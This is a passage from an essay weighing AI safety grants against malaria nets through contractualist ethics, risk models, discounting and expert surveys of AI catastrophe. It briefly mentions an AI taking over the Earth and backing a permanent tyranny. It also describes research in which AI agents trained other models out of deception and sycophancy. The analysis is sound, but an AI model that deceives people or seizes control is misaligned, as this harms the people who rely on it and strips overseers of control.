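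Ex ante, each patient gains a near-certainty of survival, while each citizen's risk falls by one in two million. A fully non-aggregative theory therefore favours the patients. Partial aggregation could favour the research only if the citizens' claims were strong enough to be added together. Curran argues that they aren't, using the example of a man who sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but it would be wrong for him to stay where he is. A claim to avoid a tiny risk of death therefore fails Voorhoeve's test against a claim to avoid a very large one.

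The ex post version counts the claims of whoever would actually die, regardless of who that is likely to be. This would favour the research if the citizens' risks were independent, because Arthur could then be almost sure of saving about 50 people, but in an AI catastrophe their risks are correlated. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, gives the example of 1,000 people whose risk of death can each be cut by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of saving at least one of them is about 63% if they have separate cases of a disease, but only 0.1% if they are all on the same ship.

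Arthur's research is like the ship. It gives rise to 100 million possible claims against death, but Curran discounts each to one two-millionth of its full strength, so no single claim can outweigh a patient's. She thinks partial aggregation should ignore them too, because Arthur can't tell the patients that he expects their deaths to save anyone else. All four theories therefore require him to treat the patients.

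An opponent could discount claims for improbability only after testing whether they are relevant. Death is as bad for a citizen as for a patient, so the citizens' claims would pass the test, and after the discount they would still be worth 50 lives together. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many travellers time but expose the one inhabitant of a remote island to a minute risk from a falling plane. If the islander's possible death counted in full at first, the travellers' convenience would be irrelevant, and the flight path would be forbidden however small the risk. This is a good reply, since almost any public project carries some remote risk of killing somebody.

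### Why contractualism seems to favour nets

*If contractualism, then AMF*, a paper from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies similar reasoning to real charities. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People can object only on their own behalf, so they can't combine small objections into a large one.

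Rethink Priorities uses the ex ante version and extends it to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to the other 200. Helping the 200 saves two lives in expectation, while helping Amy saves half a life, but her claim probably takes priority because she has much more at stake than any one of the others. Future people's claims are weaker still, since any particular possible person is extremely unlikely ever to exist.

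The example grant lowers each living person's risk by one in a million. GiveWell's figures for the Congo net campaign suggest that about 690 additional nets avert one death. If two people sleep under each net, an average recipient's risk falls by about one in 1,400, and a small child's by several times more. One in a thousand is a reasonable round figure, which makes a recipient's claim about 1,000 times as strong as anyone's claim to the grant.

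Counting only living people, nets save more lives than the grant, 20,000 compared with 8,200. Including future lives would reverse that result if claims were added up, but not if they are compared individually. Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people have claims just as living people do. Even then, the grant improves each future person's prospects by only about one in a million, and adding more such people doesn't make any one claim stronger, just as adding passengers to the train doesn't.

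But the same reasoning counts against funding nets. A patient who will certainly die without an operation has a claim about 1,000 times as strong as a typical net recipient's. Under a strict ex ante theory, a funder should therefore spend the whole $100 million on that operation, if it cost that much, and let 20,000 children die. The ex post version avoids this, because malaria deaths are largely independent of one another and the funder can be almost certain that nets will prevent thousands of them.

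The ex post version also has a drawback, because it can favour a policy that nobody has reason to want. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. Each would rather run the one-in-a-million risk than feel sick. Ex post, one person's death outweighs any one person's nausea, so the theory favours giving everyone the pill.

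### One grant or a whole programme

Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety would clearly take priority if the risk to living people were large enough and a funder could reduce it by enough. It doubts that most people's estimates are that high, and notes that such work is often assumed to reduce the risk by one in 10,000. A reduction of that size is only a tenth of an average net recipient's gain.

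Whether the reduction is large enough depends partly on how much spending counts as one decision. Suppose, as before, that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI, with the effect proportional to spending. The next table also includes a much higher risk of 10%, assuming the danger would come soon enough to kill people alive now.

| What the funder judges | Fall in each person's risk if AI poses a 0.1% risk | Fall in each person's risk if AI poses a 10% risk |
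|---|---|---|
| One $100 million grant | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| A $10 billion programme | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Removing the whole risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Average net recipient, for comparison | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

At the higher risk, a single AI safety grant would save 820,000 living people in expectation, 41 times as many as nets would. Nets would still take priority under a strict ex ante theory, because each person's claim to the grant is a tenth as strong as a net recipient's. But 100 such grants together would give everyone a claim ten times as strong as a net recipient's, so AI safety would take priority under the same theory.

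Adding up expected lives doesn't create this conflict, because a programme's value is then the sum of the values of its parts. Comparing individual claims does, because splitting some programmes into smaller grants shrinks each person's claim. Halving a grant for nets halves the number of people who get one but not what each recipient gains, whereas halving a grant for AI safety leaves just as many people benefiting but halves what each gains. Comparing claims one grant at a time therefore counts against anything that protects everybody at once, and more so when many donors share the cost.

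Curran answers the objection that AI risk may be high by saying that the reduction in risk matters, not the starting level. That is correct for a given decision, but a funder can't tell from it whether the decision is about $100 million or $10 billion.

Her other paper is closer to this question. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city, and a government can either protect the city or save one sick man called Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but if we compare claims as in Arthur's case, the government should save Donald. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept. She suggests that governments can instead justify a whole programme of disaster prevention, because over many volcanoes, floods and earthquakes it will almost certainly save somebody.

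She doubts that this would work for catastrophic risks, because each project changes the probabilities so little that a programme would need an impractical number of them. On the ex post version, her doubt is justified even for the $10 billion programme. If no claims can be added together, spending the same money on nets still takes priority, because it would almost certainly save many children, while the programme has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing the catastrophe.

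Partial aggregation may give a different answer. It seems wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death to yourself, but much less clearly wrong if the risk is one in a hundred. If people may refuse the larger risk, their claims to be protected from it pass Voorhoeve's test and can be added up. The programme would then be worth 82 million lives, compared with about two million for nets at $5,000 per life saved.

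### Whether high stakes override individual claims

Greaves and MacAskill use what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument to defend a duty to put the far future first. According to this argument, people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral prohibition applies. They think decisions about where to give money often meet these conditions.

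They add that ignoring small individual benefits would have implausible implications in other cases. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a minute difference to the prospects of any other particular person, and so could a voter or someone cutting their carbon emissions. Yet at least some of these people seem to have a duty to act.

The general principle is unlikely to persuade anyone who would stop the train. With enough passengers, adding up their delays makes the stakes as high as one likes, and stopping the train is still the right choice. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism conflicts with a range of views that limit aggregation, and Moreno thinks Heikkinen shows convincingly that the stakes argument doesn't defeat those views.

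The examples are harder to dismiss. Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of them involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which makes the examples a poor guide to Arthur's choice between research and ten known patients. But nobody knows in advance which children a net campaign will save, so the concession gives less reason to set the examples aside when deciding whether to fund nets.

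Moreno goes further than Curran by questioning whether saving more people is better at all. She draws on the philosopher John Taurek, who imagined a supply of medicine that could save either five people or one man, David, who needs all of it. Saving the five is better for each of them and worse for David, but Taurek thought there was nobody else for whom it was better that five people survived. One response is to toss a coin, so that all six have an equal chance of surviving.

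On this view, the number of people at risk doesn't make extinction worse. But numbers can matter indirectly, because so many future people will probably include some who are worse off than anyone today and could gain more from help. Moreno thinks the small probability of helping them generally weakens their claims too much. She still accepts work on extinction risk where the chance of success is high enough, and suggests that this favours the near to medium term over the very distant future. Whether work meets her condition again depends on how much it reduces the risk, and therefore on whether the funder judges a grant or a programme.

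### The cost of rejecting longtermism on principle

Some critics believe longtermism would be false even if people had promising ways to help an enormous future population. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* (2023) shows that this position requires giving up principles that are hard to reject. One of his proofs compares outcomes in which a great life scores 1 and an acceptable one 0. A dash means the person never exists. The names are added for illustration.

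| Outcome | Ann (alive now) | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Better future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The better future and the rearranged outcome both contain two great lives and one acceptable one, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. The rearranged outcome contains the same people as the better present, and is better for Ben and worse for nobody, so it is better than the better present. The better future is therefore also better than the better present. This last step assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

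Wilkinson then adds risk. He starts with a guaranteed improvement to the future and repeatedly makes it slightly less likely but vastly larger, until its probability is one in a thousand. Someone who still prefers the guaranteed benefit to people alive now must say that, at some step, no gain in everyone's welfare, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. He finds this absurd. He also assumes that an improvement is still an improvement if it adds an extremely well-off person, which lets him extend the results to futures with more people.

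Moreno has to accept some of these drawbacks, and would most naturally reject the idea that it doesn't matter who has which life. Curran doesn't have to accept any of them, because her view is about what people ought to do, while Wilkinson's proofs are about which outcomes and prospects are better. She can accept every step of his proofs and still hold that Arthur is required to treat the patients, just as she can accept that a very long train would make the man's death the better outcome.

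### What a single funder can justify

Curran's argument therefore still works as an objection to relying on future lives alone. If AI poses a 0.1% risk, eliminating that risk entirely would give each person a claim no stronger than that of the average person who receives a net. Someone who limits aggregation this strictly has good reason to choose nets over the example grant, even with 100 trillion possible descendants at stake.

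The objection is much weaker when the risk is high and near. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk and 100 funders each have $100 million. If each funder compares claims one grant at a time, they will all buy bed nets. Together they will have passed up a programme that would have improved almost everyone's chance of survival by one in a hundred. A newborn whom nets would protect for several years might do about as well either way, but most other people who sleep under the nets would have better prospects with the AI programme. This outcome seems hard to defend on a view based on what funders can justify to each person.

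However, judging the whole programme can be too generous. Curran points out that a useless project could gain approval by joining a programme that was justified without it. A funder would therefore need to check both that the programme is justified and that the grant adds its share of the reduction in risk. A donor giving $100 million also can't appeal to the effects of $10 billion unless other funders will provide the rest.

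This problem affects a government less than it affects a private donor, because a government can decide on an entire programme. In Effective Thesis' *Evaluating Strong Longtermism*, Heikkinen very tentatively suggests that strong longtermism should guide institutions and public bodies rather than individual morality. That would fit the difference between one grant and a programme, though a public body would still have to show that its spending reduced the risk enough to compete with the claims of people it could otherwise help.

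## How long a reduction in risk keeps its value

Preventing extinction this century gives humanity a long future only if it also survives the centuries that follow. Greaves and MacAskill expect it to, and on their restricted estimate the example grant makes 100 million future lives possible. A funder who expects later centuries to be as dangerous as this one would estimate far fewer, even if they value every future life equally.

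### The same danger in every century

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, works out how much smaller, starting from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

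*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The probability of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for the later ones, which comes to *v* ÷ *r*. The programme is therefore worth

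*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether that risk is 20% or 2%, because when the risk is higher, the programme removes more danger but protects a shorter future. Even removing all of it is worth only one century.

The example grant lowers the risk by a fixed one in a million, which is 1/200,000 of a 20% risk and 1/1,000 of a 0.1% risk. It adds the same amount to humanity's chance of surviving the century in both cases, but survival is worth more when the risk is lower. Counting this century, the future that survival makes possible is worth five centuries at a 20% risk and 1,000 centuries at a 0.1% risk. With 10 billion lives a century, the grant is therefore worth 50,000 lives at the higher risk, at $2,000 per life, and ten million lives at the lower risk, at $10 per life.

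Even at 20%, the grant does more good than nets, which save 20,000 lives, and the two are equal only at 50%. But at 20% the grant does just 2.5 times as much good as nets, down from 5,000 times, so nets would be the better choice if the programme removed only a third as much risk as the example assumes.

AI safety work can be worth more when AI is more dangerous. If the grant again removes a thousandth of the risk from AI, the figure of 50,000 lives applies if AI poses a 0.1% risk and other dangers pose 19.9%. If AI instead posed half of the 20%, removing a thousandth of its share would lower the total risk by one in 10,000 and be worth five million lives. A programme loses value when the danger comes from sources it doesn't affect, or from later centuries.

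### Growing futures and lasting protection

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. Later centuries might be more valuable than this one, because more people live in them or live better. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the first, and if it grows quadratically, 100 times. A programme might also cut the risk by the same fraction in every later century. Applying Thorstad's formulas to the example grant gives these numbers of lives, or their equivalent in value:

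| Assumption | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 50,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Linear growth | 250,000 | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Quadratic growth | 2.25 million | 20 billion | 20 trillion |
| Constant value, but the same proportional cut in every century | 250,000 | 100 million | 10 billion |

Growth in value over time makes the grant worth more at every level of risk, but it also makes the grant's value more sensitive to later risk, because more of the value lies further away. Raising that risk from 0.1% to 20% divides the grant's value by 200 if value is constant, by 40,000 if it grows linearly and by about nine million if it grows quadratically.

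Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and happiness doesn't rise in proportion to wealth. He also doubts that institutions founded today could keep risk low for millions of years. Knowledge may last longer than institutions, so a reliable method of aligning AI could also protect later centuries from AI, though not from other risks.

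Some researchers stop counting at a chosen date. A model that Rethink Priorities uses to compare causes gives no credit for preventing extinction after the year 3023. If there is little risk in the meantime, ten centuries of 10 billion lives each would make the grant worth about 100,000 lives. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* defends the cut-off by analogy with health programmes, whose measurable effects fade within years or decades. The analogy is weak because the effects of a health programme can fade as other people catch up, which cannot happen after extinction. The benefit of surviving this century ends only if humanity dies out later, and *r* already accounts for that.

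### Errors in the usual arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists have often overestimated the value of reducing risk. He disputes Bostrom's claim that if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The calculation treats the reduction as a one-in-100-million chance of getting all 10¹⁶ lives, which would take a billion years. Humanity would have even that chance of lasting a billion years only if it kept the risk below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries.

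No grant made today can bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million. If this generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to reach that average. Each would have to make sacrifices mostly for its successors, and none could punish a later generation that refused.

The same caution applies to the example grant. Multiplying one in a million by 100 trillion lives is correct only if 100 trillion is the expected number of lives given that humanity survives this century.

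Thorstad also objects that analysts often assess one danger as if it were the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the effect of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. On the most favourable of their three models, saving a year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $5. If the total risk from all sources is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If, in addition, the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for a good health charity.

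He also objects that longtermists often estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, rather than how many are likely to be born. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and fertility in many countries is well below the two or so needed to keep a population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. The example grant would then save about 28,000 to 38,000 lives, including those of people alive now, which is less than twice as many as nets would save.

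Fertility could recover if groups that have many children become a larger share of the population, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline. Digital minds are a more serious complication, because their designers could program them to multiply. Nobody can forecast fertility over thousands of years with much confidence, so the projection is better evidence against assuming a full planet than for any particular total.

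### Whether the danger will pass

Humanity could face a high risk today and still have a long future if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technology that could destroy them, and that those that survive become safe. High risk must be fairly new, since a species facing a 20% risk every century would have only about one chance in nine of lasting 1,000 years. But a recent rise in risk does not prove that the risk will fall again.

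Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, *s*. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which can't exceed the value of one century. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table applies the formula to the example grant, assuming a 20% risk while the danger lasts.

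| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 810,000 lives | 440,000 | 180,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 4.1 million | 1.4 million | 190,000 |
| 0.01% | 80 million | 41 million | 13 million | 1.5 million |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the grant is worth only 50,000 to 52,000 lives at any of these later risks, because humanity will almost certainly not survive that long. If the danger ends with this century, the grant is worth one million, ten million or 100 million lives, depending on the later risk, whatever today's level of risk is.

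Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting risk to fall and finds all of them too weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Countries might, for example, unite and act for humanity as a whole. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to them, whereas the risk would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20% to 0.1%.

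Thorstad has more respect for an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so society should move workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the greatest risks come from new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also describes the best use of resources, whereas in practice countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety.

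Settling other planets would protect humanity from natural disasters, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all dangers combined. An AI system that had taken over the Earth would probably not leave a Mars colony alone. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably many centuries away.

Even a small chance of a short time of perils can make the grant worth more than nets. A 1% chance that the high risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century adds about 800,000 lives to the grant's expected value, 40 times the number that nets would save. But the fall has to be permanent, because if the risk returned to 20% in one century out of ten and was 0.01% in the rest, humanity would last only about 50 centuries on average.

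### Whether AI would end the danger

These objections don't address the argument from AI, which may be the best argument for a time of perils. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) claims only that arguments which don't appeal to AI are too weak. In a later paper, he mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage every existential risk, but he leaves it aside as too large a subject.

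AI could plausibly reduce risk quickly and everywhere. A system able to keep a tyranny in power indefinitely could also monitor dangerous laboratories and enforce safety rules for just as long. AI could speed up research on vaccines and other defences, or on settling distant stars. The danger from AI itself may come mainly from a single transition, to systems more capable than people. If developers keep control of the first such systems, those systems might help them control later ones.

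This strengthens the case for AI safety more than the case for work on other risks, because if alignment research prevents a catastrophe, humanity probably has powerful systems that do what people intend. After a pandemic programme prevents one, humanity still has to get through the development of advanced AI.

But even if the AI risk ends after the transition, the example grant is worth millions of lives only if AI also reduces the other risks. Suppose the risk this century is 20%, and half of it comes from AI. If the AI half never returns but the other half recurs in every later century, the grant is worth 100,000 lives, only twice as many as if the AI risk also recurred.

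Advanced AI might increase later risks. AI that speeds up research on vaccines could also speed up research on pathogens, and later technologies may be more destructive than any known today. If many rival companies and governments control powerful systems, no one may be able to enforce common rules. Each new generation of systems might also bring a new alignment problem. A single power strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also impose a permanent tyranny.

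Nobody has yet shown that AI would make the world permanently safer, so it would be rash to treat this as likely. But a probability below 1% is hard to justify, and even 1% would make the grant much better than nets on these figures.

The value of preventing a tyranny also depends on how long it would last. If an AI-backed regime had a 10% chance of collapsing each century, it would last about ten centuries on average, so preventing it would spare people only that many centuries of misery.

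### Discounting future lives

Many economists give benefits less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of *d* a year, a benefit *t* years from now counts for 1 ÷ (1 + *d*)ᵗ as much as the same benefit today. At 3%, that weight falls 19-fold over 100 years and 2.6 million-fold over 500. Discounting at 3% has the same effect on a calculation as assuming a constant extinction risk of about 2.9% a year, or roughly 95% a century.

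At that rate, 100 million lives a year forever are worth only 3.3 billion lives today. Adding the 8.2 billion people now alive makes the example grant worth about 11,500 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on nets. The dispute about later risk then hardly matters, because raising the risk from 0.1% to 20% a century lowers the future's discounted total only from 3.3 billion lives to 3.1 billion.

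Pure time preference uses the same arithmetic as an allowance for extinction, but the justification is different. An allowance for extinction discounts future people's welfare because they may never exist. Pure time preference discounts it simply because it comes later, even if those people are certain to exist. At a rate of 3% a year, saving one life today would be better than saving two million lives in 500 years. A milder form might be defended on the grounds that people may care more about their children than about remote descendants, but that is a weak reason for a funder who tries to be impartial. Thorstad points out that opponents of longtermism may not need pure time preference, because a high risk of extinction already reduces the future's expected value.

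The economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, or about 10% a century. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this was at least ten times too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* observes that a funder who finds both figures equally credible should use a rate much closer to Ng's. Humanity lasts 1,000 years on average at 0.1% a year, and 10,000 years at 0.01%. The average of the two is 5,500 years, which is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.018% a year and makes the example grant worth about 550,000 lives. A funder who includes extinction in the discount rate shouldn't count it again when estimating how long humanity will last.

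Discount rates can also reflect economic growth. In the standard formula, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey,

discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

where *δ* is pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *δ* is zero, *η* is 1.5 and *g* is 2%, the rate is 3%. After a century of such growth, people consume about seven times as much, and an extra dollar does them roughly a 19th as much good as it would do someone today. As Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, note, a funder can therefore discount future consumption without discounting future welfare.

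The growth term applies to extra dollars for people who will be rich anyway. Someone who dies in an AI catastrophe loses a whole life, and being rich doesn't make that loss smaller. Consistently converting lives into money gives the same answer. When an extra dollar is worth a 19th as much to people, they will give up at least 19 times as many dollars to avoid the same risk of death, so the value of a statistical life rises at least enough to offset the growth term. A catastrophe that left later generations poorer than people today would make *g* negative, so an extra dollar for them would count for more.

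### Disasters that leave survivors

Even if the future is long and a funder doesn't discount it, extinction may not be the only disaster with permanent effects. Parfit's comparison of the two wars assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could eventually rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden find that in two of the three economic models they examine, the population isn't guaranteed to return to its earlier level.

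One way to measure the persistence of a loss is to divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction the ratio is one, since both percentages are 100. If the population recovers from a smaller disaster, the ratio is below one. If governments think only of people alive now, and spend so that the last dollar on each risk does those people equal good, then a funder who cares about future people should pick the risk with the highest ratio. The ratio still shows which losses last even if governments spend less carefully than this.

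If social norms determine how many children people have, a disaster that kills half the population leaves it half as large as it would otherwise have been. This effect lasts as long as the norms do, and the ratio is one. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land and income each, so they have more children until the population reaches its old limit.

In economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker's model, wages rise after a disaster that kills workers but spares machines. Higher income lets people afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost pay, so the population can recover or shrink further. With standard parameter values, it partly recovers if the disaster kills less than about 13% of people, but a deadlier disaster leads to a permanent loss larger than the initial loss. The ratio of permanent to initial loss peaks when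 about 35% die. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on these numbers.

They put more trust in a simpler result. If a nuclear war destroys half the people and half the factories, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. Wages don't change, so people have no economic reason to have more children, and the population stays half as large as it would have been.

The same reasoning can apply to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 on nets to save a life and $40,000 on extra capital for the person saved, to keep capital per person the same. Spending $100 million this way would permanently raise the population by about one part in 3.6 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, that does about 1,000 times as much good as their pandemic programme but less than a third as much as AI safety, which Alexandrie and Eden leave out of the comparison. The example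 grant still does more good than saving lives, but 3.6 times as much instead of thousands of times as much.

If norms alone determine fertility, the population gain from nets lasts without the extra capital. Saving 20,000 children raises today's population by 2.4 parts in a million, and would raise every later generation by the same proportion. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, nets would be worth about 244 million of them and the example grant 100 million. Nets have the same 2.4-to-one lead when only people alive today count. But parents who lose a child may have another, which would reduce the effect, and fertility norms are unlikely to stay the same for a million years.

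Estimates of a very large future often assume that people will fill the space and resources available. Extinction would then be far worse than smaller disasters, from which the population would recover, as Parfit thought. Alexandrie and Eden suggest that AI could lead to such population growth if machine labour grows until energy or land runs short. If fertility stays low instead, the population may never recover from a disaster, but there would also be far fewer future people. If 30 billion people are still to be born and the population does not recover, nets would be worth about 93,000 lives and the example grant about 38,000.

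## How much risk a grant removes

Every value put on the example grant so far assumes that $100 million lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. Nobody has measured such a fall, and there is only one world in which to try. But a funder can split the assumption into parts and look for evidence on each:

fall in risk = *p* × *a* × *m*

Here *p* is the probability of an AI catastrophe if the funder keeps its money, *a* is the share of that probability that safety work could remove, and *m* is the share of the removable part that the grant buys. If *p* is Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% and spending can remove at most half the risk, as Jones assumes, the grant must buy 0.2% of the removable part, so 500 equally good grants, or $50 billion, would remove all of it. Many people have published opinions about *p*, but there is far less information about *a* and *m*.

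### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The research group AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received replies from about a tenth of them, and analysed 1,580 responses.

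| Who answered | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | Middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | About half gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25% |

The question has no time limit and covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so the answers are not estimates of extinction this century. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Skill at building AI systems also doesn't guarantee good judgement about their dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

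Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard, answering an adapted version of the question, gave a median estimate between 40% and 60%. Forecasters with a strong record give lower estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that these forecasters' estimates differ roughly tenfold from those of subject experts.

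People in the field have also given high figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. That article reports on a series of interviews whose makers admit that their sample isn't representative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a longer list of public figures, whose estimates range from below 0.01% to 99.9%.

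Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The similarity of their answers adds very little evidence, because the models learned from much the same text, probably including the published surveys.

For expected value, the mean of a survey matters more than the median. A funder who thought each researcher equally likely to be right would use the mean of 18%, not the median of 10%. But a few answers near 100% raise the mean a lot, and some people may say 50% when they have no idea.

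Even a much lower estimate of the risk changes the comparison with nets. A funder might halve the 2024 median to allow for disempowerment that leaves people alive, and halve it again because experts may exaggerate the dangers of their own field, which leaves 2.5%. If the catastrophe would come soon and only people alive now count, $1 billion of safety work would match nets by removing only about 0.1% of this risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume it removes 1%. If *p* is anywhere near the surveyed figures, the comparison depends mostly on whether safety work reduces the risk at all.

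### Whether a higher risk means more to gain

The grant does 100 times as much good under a survey's 10% risk as under Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% only if a dollar removes the same share of the risk in both cases. It may remove a smaller share of the larger risk if that risk is high because the problem is very hard.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the danger as a hazard that accumulates while AI systems become more capable. If the total hazard is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). In its full-speed scenario, AI goes in 18 months from automating coding to outdoing the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way, so *H* is about 1.39. Safety knowledge gained during a pause scales that hazard down. If safety work cuts *H* by 1%, the probability of catastrophe falls by these amounts:

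| Probability of catastrophe before the cut | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.095 |
| 63% | 0.37 |
| 75% | 0.35 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 |

The gain from a given piece of research grows almost in proportion to the risk of catastrophe until the risk reaches about 10%. The gain peaks when the risk is 63% and then falls, because someone who survives one danger in a very dangerous world will probably face another. On this model, someone who thinks catastrophe is 99.9% likely should expect less from the same research than someone who puts the risk at 1%.

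How much risk a grant removes also depends on when the project delivers results. In the full-speed scenario, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end, a level that would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month if it held steady. Most of the danger would still lie ahead when a one-year project delivered its results, but a two-year project would finish too late.

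### What safety work has achieved

Researchers can measure the results of some safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in other models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed training methods. They tried each method on a small model for about half an hour, got a score from a separate evaluator, and repeated this for up to 48 hours.

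Each method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The score combined three to five tests, and a method had to improve on every one to score above zero. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed fixes for seven of the faults, and on those faults the agents' best method beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

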